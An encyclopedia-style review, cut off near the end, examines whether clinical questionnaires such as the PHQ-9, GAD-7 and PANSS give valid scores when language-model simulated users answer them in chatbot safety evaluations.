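# The validity of clinical questionnaires given to simulated users in AI evaluations

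## How evaluations put clinical questionnaires to simulated users

A simulated user is a language model instructed to play a person talking to a chatbot. Evaluators use simulated users to find out how a chatbot treats people in distress. For example, one model plays a student with depression and exchanges messages with the chatbot under test. To judge how the student fared, some evaluators use questionnaires that clinicians give to patients, such as the PHQ-9, a nine-item form about symptoms of depression. Psychologists have worked out over decades what scores on these forms mean when people fill them in, but researchers agree much less about what the scores mean when a language model supplies the answers. This matters because some studies now report such scores as evidence that a chatbot harms its users.

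### Why evaluators simulate users

The most obvious reason to use simulated users is safety. Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Artificial Users and Psychotherapist Assessment*, wanted to find the faults of a chatbot for young people with depression before any of them used it. A trial with depressed volunteers would have exposed them to any harmful replies the chatbot produced. Recruitment would also have been hard, because low energy and lack of motivation are symptoms of depression and keep people out of long studies.

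Evaluators also need many conversations. Older mental health chatbots followed scripts that professionals wrote in advance, so one expert review covered everything a patient could read. A language model generates each reply anew, partly at random. The same complaint may get a sensible answer one time and a poor one the next, and a reply that suits a talkative user may fail with a withdrawn one. Simulated users provide the needed variety and require only computing time. A developer who changes the chatbot can test it again with the same simulated users.

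Simulated users differ in their personas, the descriptions that the model has to play. A persona typically covers history, symptoms, beliefs and demographics, and is part of the prompt, the text the model receives before the conversation starts. Kuhlmeier and colleagues took five case descriptions of patients aged 15 to 29 with depression from the training materials of a university outpatient clinic. Each description was 300 to 500 words long, and the researchers wrote mild, moderate and severe versions of it. They then varied age, gender and four traits that could affect the conversation: willingness to disclose personal matters, openness to the chatbot's suggestions, conversational dominance, and attitude toward mental health chatbots. This gave 2,112 possible users. In *EmoAgent*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) based their personas on a diagram from cognitive behavioural therapy that links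 a patient's beliefs to thoughts and reactions.

In the study by Kuhlmeier and colleagues, the simulated users and the chatbot ran on the same version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. They differed only in their prompts and the surrounding software.

The team tested 48 of the 2,112 possible users. Ten psychotherapists read and rated the conversations, and 48 was as many as they could rate in the hour or two each had. This limit on human rating helps explain the appeal of questionnaires, which produce a number for every conversation without anyone having to read it.

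### The instruments

The PHQ-9 is the depression module of the Patient Health Questionnaire. Patients fill it in themselves, often before seeing a doctor. It asks how often each of nine problems, including low mood, poor sleep, changes in appetite and trouble concentrating, has bothered them over the last two weeks. "Not at all" scores 0, "several days" 1, "more than half the days" 2 and "nearly every day" 3, so totals run from 0 to 27. Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001), in *The PHQ-9*, set thresholds at 5, 10, 15 and 20 for mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression. They chose these values partly because clinicians find them easy to remember and partly because other thresholds made no noticeable difference to how the scores tracked patients' health, so the line between 14 and 15 is not a natural break in the illness.

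The threshold most used in practice is 10. To test it, mental health professionals interviewed 580 primary care patients by telephone within 48 hours of the questionnaire, without knowing their scores. Of the patients with major depression, 88% had scored 10 or more, and of those without it, 88% had scored below 10. But only 41 of the 580 patients had major depression, so of the 103 who scored 10 or more, only 36 had the disorder. A high score is therefore a reason for further assessment, and a clinician still has to rule out normal bereavement, physical causes and a history of mania before making a diagnosis.

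The ninth item of the PHQ-9 asks about thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm. Researchers who prefer not to ask it use the PHQ-8, which keeps the other eight items. *A Brief Measure for Assessing Generalized Anxiety Disorder* (Spitzer, Kroenke and colleagues, 2006) reports that the two versions perform almost identically.

That paper's main subject is the GAD-7, a related questionnaire for anxiety. It has the same two-week window and the same four answers, applied to seven problems that range from feeling nervous to "feeling afraid as if something awful might happen". Totals run from 0 to 21, with thresholds at 5, 10 and 15 for mild, moderate and severe anxiety. Among 965 patients whom professionals interviewed, 89% of those with generalized anxiety disorder scored 10 or more, as did 18% of those without it. About 23% of all the patients scored that high, roughly three times the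 share who had the disorder.

The choice of cutoff depends on what the score is used for. Stochl, Fried and colleagues (2022) explain in *On dimensionality, measurement invariance, and suitability of sum scores* that England's NHS talking-therapy programme counts a patient as a case if they score at least 10 on the PHQ-9 or at least 8 on the GAD-7, and as recovered once both scores fall below those cutoffs.

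Neither form has to be given on paper. In *Psychometric Properties of a Chatbot Version of the PHQ-9* (Dosovitsky, Kim and Bunge, 2021), a chatbot sent the items one at a time, by text message, to 3,895 people in the United States and Canada. The answers to the nine items agreed with one another about as well as they do on paper. In that study a machine asked the questions, and people answered about two weeks they had lived through. Those roles are reversed with simulated users, so the study is a poor precedent for them.

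The PANAS, introduced in Watson, Clark and Tellegen's *Development and Validation of Brief Measures of Positive and Negative Affect* (1988), measures mood with ten words for positive feelings and ten for negative ones. Respondents rate each word from 1 (very slightly or not at all) to 5 (extremely). Each list has its own total, from 10 to 50, because positive and negative feelings vary fairly independently. A bored person, for example, may score low on both. Depending on the instructions, respondents rate their feelings at this moment, today, over the past few weeks or in general (UBC Sauder, *Positive and Negative Affect Scale (PANAS)*), so a score means little unless one knows which instructions were used. The PANAS has no threshold for illness because it was designed to measure general mood rather than a particular disorder.

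For delusions, evaluators use the Peters Delusions Inventory (PDI), usually in its 21-item version. It is also a self-report questionnaire, written for the general population, where milder forms of delusional thinking are fairly common. Each item asks whether the respondent ever has a certain kind of experience, such as feeling that people are dropping hints about them. Anyone who says yes then rates how distressing the belief is, how much it occupies them and how firmly they hold it, the three dimensions listed in NITRC's *The 21-Item Peters et al. Delusions Inventory (PDI-21)*. Unlike the PHQ-9, which has a two-week window and a cut-off of 10, the PDI asks about experiences at any time and has no standard clinical cut-off. A high score places someone toward the upper end of a range that also includes healthy people.

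Unlike all of these, the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale (PANSS) is filled in by a trained clinician rather than the patient. *The positive and negative syndrome scale (PANSS) for schizophrenia* (1987) introduced it with a study of 101 people with schizophrenia. It has seven items on positive symptoms such as hallucinations, seven on negative symptoms such as emotional withdrawal, and 16 on general psychopathology. The clinician scores each item from 1 (absent) to 7 (extreme), so someone with no symptoms gets a total of 30. *Benefits of Social Contact in Individuals With Psychotic Symptoms* uses bands in which totals of 58, 75, 95 and 116 correspond to "mildly", "moderately", "markedly" and "severely" ill.

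In a PANSS rating, as Opler, Yavorsky and Daniel (2017) describe it, the rater conducts a semi-structured interview, weighs the patient's answers against the behavior they observe, and adds reports from caregivers or treating staff. The rating usually covers the past week. The rater assesses blunted affect, a flattening of emotional expression, by observing the patient during the interview. Two items, both about avoiding other people, are rated entirely on information from someone who knows the patient. The PANSS Institute requires raters to complete training and certification before they use the scale. EmoAgent turned the scale into a self-report, so the simulated user acts as patient, observer and informant. This version keeps the PANSS name and symptom areas, but the thresholds and the evidence behind them come from clinicians' ratings.

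### Three ways of producing a score

A reported "PHQ-9 score" for a simulated user can come from quite different procedures. In the most direct one, the evaluator gives the items to the model that plays the persona, the model answers in character, and the evaluator adds up the points. Kuhlmeier and colleagues did this before the conversations to check their own prompts, and kept only the personas whose totals fell in the intended range: 5 to 9 for mild, 10 to 19 for moderate, 20 to 27 for severe. EmoAgent gives the questionnaire both before and after the conversation, and includes the chat history the second time. In either case, each answer is text that the model generates from the persona, the wording of the question and any earlier conversation.

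Alternatively, a separate language model, called an LLM judge, can read the transcript afterwards and fill in the form on the user's behalf, as evaluators have done with the PANAS. The judge has only what the two parties wrote. A chat about a quarrel with a manager may never touch on sleep or appetite, which account for two of the PHQ-9's nine items, so the judge has to infer those scores or enter zero. The nearest equivalent with people is a form that an interviewer reads aloud. For the GAD-7, Spitzer and colleagues found good agreement between patients' own forms and the interviewers' versions, at 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement. But those interviewers put every question to the patient, which a judge working from a finished transcript cannot do.

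Some simulators instead keep a running number for an inner state, such as distress at 6 out of 10. After each chatbot reply, the simulator updates the number, either by a fixed rule or by having the model choose a new value, and includes it in the instructions for the next message. A simulated user at 8 therefore writes differently from one at 3, whereas a questionnaire given at the end doesn't affect the conversation. The evaluator can also follow the number turn by turn. However, a home-made distress scale has not been validated on patients, so a score of 6 has no meaning beyond the designer's rule.

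### Validity and reliability

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a stated interpretation of a score. Calling the PHQ-9 "validated" is therefore incomplete without saying what its score is taken to indicate, and in whom. Psychologists use the term "construct" for the unobserved condition that a form should measure, which here is the severity of depression. To support the interpretation that a higher total means more severe depression, Kroenke and colleagues showed that patients with higher totals functioned worse on all six scales of a general health survey, lost more days to disability and visited clinics more often. As expected, the correlation was strongest with the survey's mental health scale (0.73), and it was weaker with days of disability (0.39). Like the telephone interviews, this evidence links the answers to something other than the form itself.

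Interpreting a questionnaire's scores in a new way requires new evidence. Therapists who read a falling total as recovery assume that the items keep the same relation to depression from one session to the next, a form of measurement invariance. Stochl and colleagues tested that assumption separately, on patients in therapy. They warn that if the scores do not reflect the condition, services may keep patients in therapy longer than they need or discharge them before they have recovered.

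Reliability is the degree to which a score repeats when someone repeats the measurement, or to which the items of a form agree with one another. The PHQ-9 does well on both. Patients' own totals correlated at 0.84 with those from the telephone interview up to two days later, and Cronbach's alpha, a standard index of agreement among items with a maximum of 1, reached 0.89 in the primary care sample. A score with no reliability cannot be valid, because it is mostly noise, but a reliable score can still be invalid. Geck, Roithmeier and colleagues (2025), in *COSMIN systematic review and meta-analysis*, reviewed 119 publications on the PANSS, the standard scale in its field, as used by the clinicians it was designed for. They judged its reliability sufficient but found significant shortcomings in how well its items cover the illness and fit the three subscales that the scoring assumes.

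With language models, the difference between repeatable answers and valid ones is easy to miss. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters into a model's answers. At zero, the model gives the same or nearly the same answers each time it receives the same prompt. This repeatability comes from the setting, and it would be just as high if the answers had nothing to do with depression.

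### What a score can be about

Suppose a simulated user scores 16 on the PHQ-9, which falls in the "moderately severe" band. The persona is a 22-year-old trainee who has stopped seeing friends and sleeps badly.

If the model playing the trainee, whether GPT-4o or another, were itself in a condition like moderately severe depression, one would expect signs of it when the model plays someone else or writes computer code. To treat the score of 16 as evidence of such a condition, one would have to find something in the answers that persists when the role changes, since the same model may well score 2 a minute later as a cheerful neighbour.

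A more cautious reader takes the 16 to mean that the trainee, as the model portrays the character, has symptoms of about that severity. People talk about characters in novels in this way, and one can check the claim by comparing the answers with the persona and with what the trainee says in conversation. Kuhlmeier and colleagues needed only this reading to screen their personas. A trainee written as moderately depressed would have passed with a 16, because that score would have shown that the model had played the part as written.

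The most ambitious reading is that real people in the trainee's situation would score around 16, or would do so after a conversation like the trainee's. Only data from people can show whether this is true. In the interview sample of Kroenke and colleagues, 36 patients scored between 15 and 19. Of these, 14 had major depression, 14 had another depressive disorder and eight had no depressive disorder. Those patients were in primary care and answered about their own lives, and there is no basis yet for expecting the same split among 36 simulated users with the same totals. Evaluators do sometimes make claims about real people from simulated data. Qiu and colleagues conclude from simulated conversations that emotionally engaging dialogues "can lead to psychological deterioration in vulnerable users".

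There are three views on which of these claims the scores can support. The most favourable is that a carefully built simulated user answers consistently with the condition it portrays, so its score measures that condition. Critics reply that psychologists developed and tested these questionnaires on people, and that the scores lose their established meaning when a language model answers, whatever role it is playing. The third view is that a score at best summarises the conversation, like a reader's rating of how bleak it sounds, and does not measure a condition in anyone.

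## The case that the scores capture a simulated user's condition

Evaluators who rely on questionnaire scores attribute the condition to the character, so they need not believe that a language model can be depressed. The persona specifies what the character believes, how they sleep and what they want from the chatbot, and the model has to keep every reply consistent with it. If the replies and the questionnaire answers both come from the same portrayal, a PHQ-9 total indicates how depressed the character is, and it should change when a conversation changes the portrayal. An established questionnaire also has advantages over a home-made rating, because its items cover the symptoms clinicians ask about and teams that test different chatbots can compare their results.

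### Patients built from clinical research

Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, built 15 simulated patients with alcohol use disorder to test chatbots that act as therapists. They took five types of drinker from an earlier analysis of 1,484 people with alcohol dependence in a US national survey. The largest type (31.5%) consists of young adults who started early and have few other disorders, and the smallest (9.2%) consists of chronic, severe cases with many other disorders. The researchers placed each type at three stages of readiness to change: not considering it, considering it, and already acting. Each resulting persona covers 26 characteristics, from age and housing to other psychiatric diagnoses. Ten of these are psychological states, such as hopelessness and craving, each with a starting value from 1 to 5.

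The ten values change during therapy. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro plays every patient and produces each reply in five steps. It interprets the therapist's message in light of the patient's beliefs, updates the ten values, writes down why they changed, picks a way of coping with the emotion, and composes the patient's words. In one example, a patient who feels beyond help takes a suggestion to give up alcohol completely as an impossible demand, and hopelessness rises from 4 to 5. After each session, a model writes a journal of the patient's week and decides whether anything bad happened that week, such as a relapse, a suicide attempt or a decision to quit therapy.

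Steenstra and colleagues paired the patients with four ordinary chatbot set-ups, a deliberately harmful chatbot and a self-help booklet. They planned 720 sessions, four for each pairing, but only 369 took place, because many simulated patients dropped out or died by suicide.

Other teams, including EmoAgent's, start from clinical material. In *TalkDep*, for example, Wang, Perez and colleagues (2025) wrote clinically grounded personas for depression screening because earlier simulated patients often lacked clinical validity.

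### How the researchers checked the patients

Each of the 15 patients filled in a battery of questionnaires with the ten states at their starting values, and Steenstra and colleagues compared the answers with the patient's persona using two statistics. Cohen's kappa measures how far two classifications agree beyond chance. It is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance. Spearman's rho measures how similarly two sets of values rank the patients, and is 1 when the order is identical.

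| Characteristic in the persona | Questionnaire | Kappa (same category) | Rho (same order) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of alcohol use disorder | Alcohol Symptom Checklist | 0.81 | 0.997 |
| Feeling a burden to others | Interpersonal Needs Questionnaire | – | 0.98 |
| Hopelessness | Beck Hopelessness Scale | – | 0.97 |
| Confidence in staying sober | Alcohol Abstinence Self-Efficacy Scale | – | 0.91 |
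| Depression | PHQ-9 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| Craving | Penn Alcohol Craving Scale | – | 0.83 |
| Anxiety | GAD-7 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Negative core beliefs | Dysfunctional Attitude Scale | – | 0.61 |

Agreement was perfect on plain facts such as name, age and smoking status. The PHQ-9 combines a high rho with a low kappa. This can happen if, for example, most patients are scored one severity band too high but in the right order. An evaluator can use such scores to tell which of two patients has the more severe depression. They are a weak basis for calling either patient moderately depressed, or for counting how many patients cross the threshold of 10. All the figures are rough because they rest on 15 patients. The 0.70 for the GAD-7 is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.9.

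The researchers then asked nine people how real the patients seemed. Six were professionals, including clinical psychologists, social workers and family doctors, and three were graduate students in psychology or nursing. Each read three or four cases from a set of 30 first sessions and rated them from 1 to 5, with an average of 3.77. Raters gave their highest scores to the journals and the bad events of the following week (4.27), and their lowest to the claim that the patient could pass for a real one (3.47). One rater thought a patient talked "like a dramatic Disney movie", while another was reminded of a client of the same age.

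The raters saw the persona, the ten values and the model's reasons for changing them, so some of their praise was for consistency. One remarked that "all of the constructs and the numbers you've assigned match the profile". The set contained no transcripts of real patients for comparison. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation (2026)*, a study of simulated students with ADHD, acknowledges this limit. Agreement between its experts and language models about generated text does not validate the personas against the experiences of people with ADHD.

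### Scores that rise with severity

*The threat of synthetic respondents extends to clinical mental health screening* provides broader evidence than fifteen patients with one main disorder. It covers 2,106 synthetic personas and seven standard screening instruments for mood, anxiety, obsessive-compulsive, trauma-related, psychotic, neurodegenerative and eating disorders. A commercial language model received only a brief description of each persona's diagnosis. On five of the seven instruments, personas with the matching diagnosis scored above the clinical cut-off, and scores rose steadily with their assigned severity.

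*Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) found the same gradient for ADHD in seven language models. On a questionnaire that runs from 0 to 36, personas with low, moderate and high ADHD averaged 1.2, 18.5 and 29.0. The assigned persona accounted for 92% of the variation in scores and the choice of model for less than 1%.

These results matter because a questionnaire on which healthy and severely ill characters scored alike would be useless to an evaluator. There is also some evidence that the items cluster in simulated answers much as they do in people's. Together, the findings make a respectable case that the scores follow the assigned condition across several disorders and many models.

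### Whether the answers only repeat the prompt

A simpler explanation for much of this is that the model was repeating its prompt. When the simulated patients in the study by Steenstra and colleagues filled in their questionnaires, the prompt contained the full persona and the values of the ten states. A patient whose prompt put hopelessness at 5 out of 5, for example, answered the Beck Hopelessness Scale, and the researchers then correlated the answers with the values in the prompts. They did the same with the patient's name, which the model repeated from the prompt with perfect agreement. Repeating a name is not a measurement, and it is hard to see why the 0.97 correlation for hopelessness should count for much more.

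The hopelessness scale requires more than copying, because the model has to work out how a very hopeless person would respond to differently worded statements. A model that can do this has learned how hopelessness appears in questionnaire answers. But scores can put every persona in the right order and stay the same each time even if there is no simulated character. A programmer could get both results from a table that turns "mild" into a PHQ-9 total of 7, "moderate" into 12 and "severe" into 23.

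Psychologists would call this use of a questionnaire a manipulation check. A researcher who plays sad music to volunteers may ask them afterwards how sad they feel, to check that the music worked. Evaluators need the same kind of check, and Kuhlmeier and colleagues used the PHQ-9 this way to screen their personas. If the check fails, there is little point in continuing. If it succeeds, the evaluator knows that the model followed the instruction when it filled in the form, but not whether the same severity also shapes how the character talks or reacts to a chatbot's replies.

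There is some evidence that the instruction shapes what the character says as well as its answers on the form. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues had each persona describe a day at work, and three language models rated the descriptions without access to the persona. Their ratings also followed the assigned severity, at 0.4, 15.6 and 20.0 for low, moderate and high ADHD. Five psychologists rated 20 of the descriptions and agreed closely with the models.

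However, models can get a middling score on this questionnaire while showing hardly any sign of ADHD in what they write. Without any persona, they gave themselves an average of 14.7, not far below the moderate persona, but their descriptions of a workday scored only 2.2.

Defenders can reply that psychologists validate questionnaires for people in much the same way, by giving a new depression questionnaire, for example, to diagnosed patients and to healthy people and checking that the patients score higher. This check, called known-groups validation, proves little by itself, but psychologists drop a questionnaire that fails it. It seems unfair to dismiss the check in simulated users when it counts in patients.

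Proponents are right that checking whether scores differ between groups with and without a condition is necessary, but the check provides weaker evidence with simulated users. In the study by Kroenke and colleagues, professionals made the diagnoses independently of the PHQ-9 scores. The patients were ill before they filled in the questionnaire, and nobody had told them how ill to appear. An evaluator of simulated users creates the groups by writing the prompts and then finds the same groups in the answers.

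A closer human parallel is a study in which healthy volunteers are asked to answer as if they were severely depressed. If they score high, psychologists conclude that people can fake the form, not that it has measured the volunteers' depression. *The threat of synthetic respondents extends to clinical mental health screening* similarly treats its 2,106 convincing personas as a danger to online research, because coherent answers no longer indicate that a real patient filled in the questionnaire.

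### Personas without a stated severity

The objection is weaker if nobody writes the severity into the prompt. *Developing Virtual Personas from User-Level Social Media Data* (2026) describes personas condensed from the hand-anonymised posting histories of Italian Reddit users who reported depressive or anxious distress. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 repeatedly for each persona, with either a basic prompt or one that added clinical detail. The study compared the results with a psychologist's symptom ratings.

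Repeated PHQ-9 totals for the same persona agreed well. The intraclass correlation for single runs, roughly the share of score variation that comes from differences between personas rather than between runs, was 0.84 to 0.88. Kroenke and colleagues found a similar value, 0.84, when patients answered twice. But a patient can feel different after a day or two, while the persona is identical in every run, so the variation between runs is chance in the model's output. Some items were also more stable than others, so two runs can reach similar totals through different symptoms.

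Of several combinations of model and prompt, DeepSeek-V4-Pro with the basic prompt agreed most closely with the psychologist, at a correlation of .98. Agreement was weaker on the GAD-7, and its stability depended on which model answered. The added clinical detail affected the two questionnaires differently.

The .98 correlation is weaker evidence if it comes from a small number of personas, because a few extreme cases could then produce a very high correlation. It also doesn't measure whether the scores are at the right level, since it would be the same if every persona scored five points too high.

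What the psychologist read matters even more. A psychologist who rates the posts, or the persona condensed from them, works from the same material as the model. Agreement would then mean that the model infers much the same symptoms from a person's writing as a trained reader does, which takes more than repeating a severity label. It would not show how depressed the Reddit user was. Only the user's own answers or a diagnostic interview could establish that. People who post about their distress may also differ from other patients.

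In *SeSaMe*, Choube, Das Swain and Mishra (2024) gave GPT-4 a real person's answers to one questionnaire, had it predict the same person's answers to another, and compared the prediction with the person's actual answers. With data from 369 people, GPT-4 was good at predicting the PHQ-9 from the GAD-7 and vice versa. Its results were uneven across the other scales, which covered stress, loneliness and general well-being.

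Anxious people are often depressed too, and the prompt contained the person's own symptom ratings, which makes the success with the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 less surprising. A persona for a chatbot test usually doesn't include a real person's symptom ratings. Choube and colleagues also used the predicted scores to train software that screens for depression and anxiety from call and text logs. It detected anxiety better than software trained on real scores, mild depression about equally well, and moderate to severe depression less well.

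*Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test. Six language models played the patients from five published cases of women with eating disorders, each with a known score on the EDE-Q, a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 6. The prompts left out the scores. The result was excellent for a known-groups test, since a healthy persona averaged no more than 0.27 and the patients averaged 5.2.

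The models did much worse at telling the patients apart. The most severe case had a real score of 5.25, and the models put her between 4.9 and 5.7. The mildest had a real score of 2.64, and the models put her between 4.1 and 5.4. Four of the six models gave a higher score to a woman whose real score was 4.30 than to the most severe case.

Answers to individual items help explain this. On items about restricting food, the characters' scores differed in line with their cases. On items about body shape and weight, nearly all the characters scored close to the maximum, as if every eating disorder meant complete dissatisfaction with one's body. Giving the models full case descriptions produced almost the same results as giving them only a diagnosis and a few figures. The models were also very consistent in their errors. For 30% of the combinations of item and condition, all 50 runs produced the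 same answer.

Haase and colleagues also had language models rate what the characters said, without showing the models the personas. These ratings averaged 5.15, almost the same as the characters' own 5.20, although the raters often disagreed about individual conversations. On average, then, the questionnaire scores were a fair description of the characters as portrayed, but the characters did not match the real patients. This supports the modest form of the favourable view, that the score describes a character, and counts against using it to estimate the score of a real person with the same history.

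The eating disorder results suggest that models grade severity less well when they have to infer it from a history than when the prompt states it, as it did for ADHD. The comparison is loose because the disorders and questionnaires differ. Haase and colleagues think PHQ-9 scores may be less prone to piling up near the maximum.

### Agreement at one moment and sensitivity to change

Evaluations such as EmoAgent measure simulated users more than once. A questionnaire can distinguish between people well at one moment and still be useless for tracking them over time. For example, people with severe depression have usually had more episodes than people with mild depression, so counting past episodes helps tell the two groups apart, but the count cannot fall when treatment works. To show that a questionnaire is sensitive to change, researchers must find that scores move in people whose condition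 has changed according to other evidence and stay the same in people whose condition is stable.

When a simulated user answers a questionnaire for the second time, the prompt usually still contains the persona, which describes the character as they were at the start. If the answers depend mainly on that description, the score may stay the same whatever the chatbot did. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues had their personas talk to a neutral partner for 18 turns and measured them at three points. The questionnaire scores of characters with high ADHD rose by 0.2 points, even though the characters became milder in the text, where ratings of what they said fell by 3.5 points.

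The flat scores are defensible, since a neutral chat should not cure ADHD, but they are no evidence that scores would move when they should. In the eating disorder study, scores moved with little reason, rising by 0.08 to 0.22 points in four of five models over nine exchanges with a neutral listener.

Steenstra and colleagues let the persona change over time. At the start of each session, their simulated patients complete the SURE, a questionnaire about recovery from substance use, and the prompt includes the current values of the ten states and the transcripts of earlier sessions. Follow-up scores may therefore again repeat what is in the prompt. If the model raised hopelessness from 4 to 5 after a therapist's remark, the next questionnaire prompt contains the 5, and a worse score may reflect only that change. The researchers' questionnaire check covered the starting values but not whether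 a real patient's hopelessness would rise after the same remark.

The deliberately harmful chatbot could have tested the scores, since its patients should get worse. They rated their session much lower than the other four chatbots' patients rated theirs, and none returned for a second. But patients complete the SURE before each session, so the study has no recovery score from any patient after harmful therapy.

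With the other set-ups, recovery scores over the four weeks improved with two of the chatbots, showed no clear trend with the other two and declined with the booklet. These trends exclude the weeks after a patient dropped out or died. Nobody has yet given the same chatbots and booklet to people with alcohol use disorder and checked whether their SURE scores move in the same directions.

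## The case that tests made for people do not measure language models

Critics argue that a questionnaire score has meaning because psychologists studied how people answer, and that no comparable research exists for language models. They consider this a more basic problem than the lack of comparison data from patients. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) compares such a score to the reading of a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of 0 would not mean that the robot had died, because it has no pulse.

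### The premises

The argument starts from how psychologists make a test. They choose a trait, write items that should reflect it, and give the items to a sample from a defined population, such as English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89. Then they estimate how strongly the answers depend on the trait, replace weak items and try again. In the simplest version, the relation between trait and answer is

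X = α + λξ + ε

where X is a person's answer to an item, ξ is their level of the trait, α is a baseline and ε is noise. The loading, λ, is the strength of the link between trait and answer. A total score tells us about the trait only if the loadings are large enough, and psychologists know the loadings only for the kind of people they tested.

The first premise is that a score gets its meaning from validation in a population. Psychologists adopted this rule long before language models existed. For example, the threshold of 10 on the PHQ-9 would be arbitrary without the patient interviews used to validate it.

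The second premise, that a language model lies outside the population, is true because the samples contained only people. Together, the two premises support the conclusion that an evaluator can't assume a model's score means what the same score means in a person, just as a school can't assume that the SAT, a test for older adolescents, works for young children. Either test might work, but someone has to check. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a systematic review, likewise treats the equivalence of traits in people and models as something researchers must test.

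The stronger conclusion, that human tests do not measure language models, requires evidence that the items relate to the trait differently in models than in people. Sühr and colleagues give the example of the statement "I am someone who is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which should reflect open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, the statement's loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so the trait explained about 36% of the variation in answers. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the whole questionnaire a hundred times, the loading was 0.25 and the share about 6%.

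The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 470 people differed in how open-minded they were, whereas the hundred runs came from one model with the same instructions and may have differed only by chance. A hundred answers from one person on one afternoon might also show a low loading. GPT-4 always gave the same answer to 18 of the 60 items, so the researchers had to exclude them. They concede that treating one model as a population is disputable, and report that earlier experiments that used personas to create variation did not reproduce the human pattern either. *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (2024) also found that the structure behind models' answers was largely arbitrary and very different from the structure behind people's answers. Formal invariance tests are the proper way to settle whether this premise is true, and the answer could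 differ between questionnaires.

Similar average scores in models and people wouldn't show that the tests measure models. On a scale from 1 to 5, human averages for the main personality traits lie between about 2.9 and 3.7. A model that chose the same option every time would also score near the middle, because reverse-keyed items would cancel the others out. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) uses human scores only as a benchmark, without claiming that the models have the same traits. The averages in that study often differed, and models generally scored higher than people on agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability.

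The last premise is that the construct a questionnaire measures, such as depression, may not exist in a model. Whether it does is partly a conceptual question, because one has to decide what would count as depression in something without sleep or appetite. Sühr and colleagues adopt a definition on which a test is valid for an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) adds that self-report assumes a respondent with agency, while a model's answers reflect many characters from its training data.

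### A questionnaire written for language models

Sühr and colleagues recommend developing tests specifically for AI. If the only problem with existing tests were that they were made for people, a test made for AI should predict what models do. Contreras (2026) tried developing such a test in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*.

Contreras derived 12 provisional dimensions from tendencies known to vary between models, such as flattering the user, refusing harmless requests and apologising too much. Each dimension has 20 statements to agree or disagree with and five scenarios with four possible responses each, for a total of 300 items. The statements describe behaviour and avoid words for feelings, as in "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". About half are reverse-keyed.

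Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation. The answers formed five groups, or factors, which Contreras named responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. The questionnaire was excellent by the usual standards. The same factors appeared in both halves of the data, and Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.93 for each factor, higher than for the PHQ-9.

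To see how the models behaved, Contreras wrote 20 prompts in the style of ordinary users, four for each factor. One asks for restaurant recommendations in a way that invites an opinion but doesn't require one. Each model answered each prompt five times, which produced 2,500 responses. LLM judges rated all of them, and 151 people rated a subset of 300.

The models' descriptions of themselves barely correlated with how people rated their behaviour. The average correlation was 0.09, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Verbosity was a partial exception at 0.40, although confirming a correlation of that size would take about 50 models. Raters often disagreed with one another, which lowers any correlation, but correcting for this left four of the five factors near zero. Counts of words and disclaimers, which involve no raters, gave similar results. The study covered only 25 models, several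 from the same families, and its 20 prompts may not reveal every tendency.

The result supports the critics' doubts about scores but weakens the case for their remedy, because a questionnaire about models' own behaviour, with items and factors developed on models, still failed to predict that behaviour. The human origin of the usual tests therefore can't be the whole problem. Contreras suggests that the rating format may bring out a "survey-taking" persona. Consistent with this, the models' rankings on the statements were unrelated to their rankings on the scenarios, even when both covered the same tendency.

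These results are also a warning for evaluators who check a model's questionnaire answers with an LLM judge, because two language models can agree when they share a bias. On responsiveness, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's. Haase and colleagues relied on this kind of agreement in their eating disorder study. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues have stronger evidence, because psychologists also rated some of their texts.

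Questions about a specific task can predict a model's behaviour better than questions about broad personality traits. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models how they intended to act in a task, such as whether they would flip cards carefully in a gambling game, and then gave them the task. On three tasks, covering risk-taking, flattery and honesty, intentions and related attitudes correlated with behaviour at 0.40 on average, which is within the range found in people. The models' scores on broad personality traits did not predict their behaviour.

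The model's answers to the questions were most closely linked to its behaviour in the task when both were in the same conversation, where it could read its earlier answers. In separate conversations, the link disappeared for flattery but remained for honesty. Giving a simulated user the PHQ-9 along with the chat history, as EmoAgent does, resembles the same-conversation case. But agreement between the form and the chat may then only mean that the model kept its answers consistent with the chat.

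### What 50 models' answers have in common

Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 human questionnaires to 50 models. These covered personality, values and well-being, and included clinical forms such as the Beck Anxiety Inventory and the DASS-21, which measures depression, anxiety and stress. Each model answered under three prompts. The neutral prompt did not specify who was answering. The "LLM analog" prompt asked the model to answer as itself, using whatever in its own functioning was closest to the human experience. The human prompt asked it to answer as a "prototypical human" would.

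The researchers calculated one main score per questionnaire for each model and looked for a common pattern. Under the neutral prompt, a single component accounted for 47.1% of the variation across the questionnaires, which is more overlap than one would expect if they measured 45 mostly separate traits. Closely related models, such as GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro, could be far apart on this component, which suggests that the later stages of training affect a model's position.

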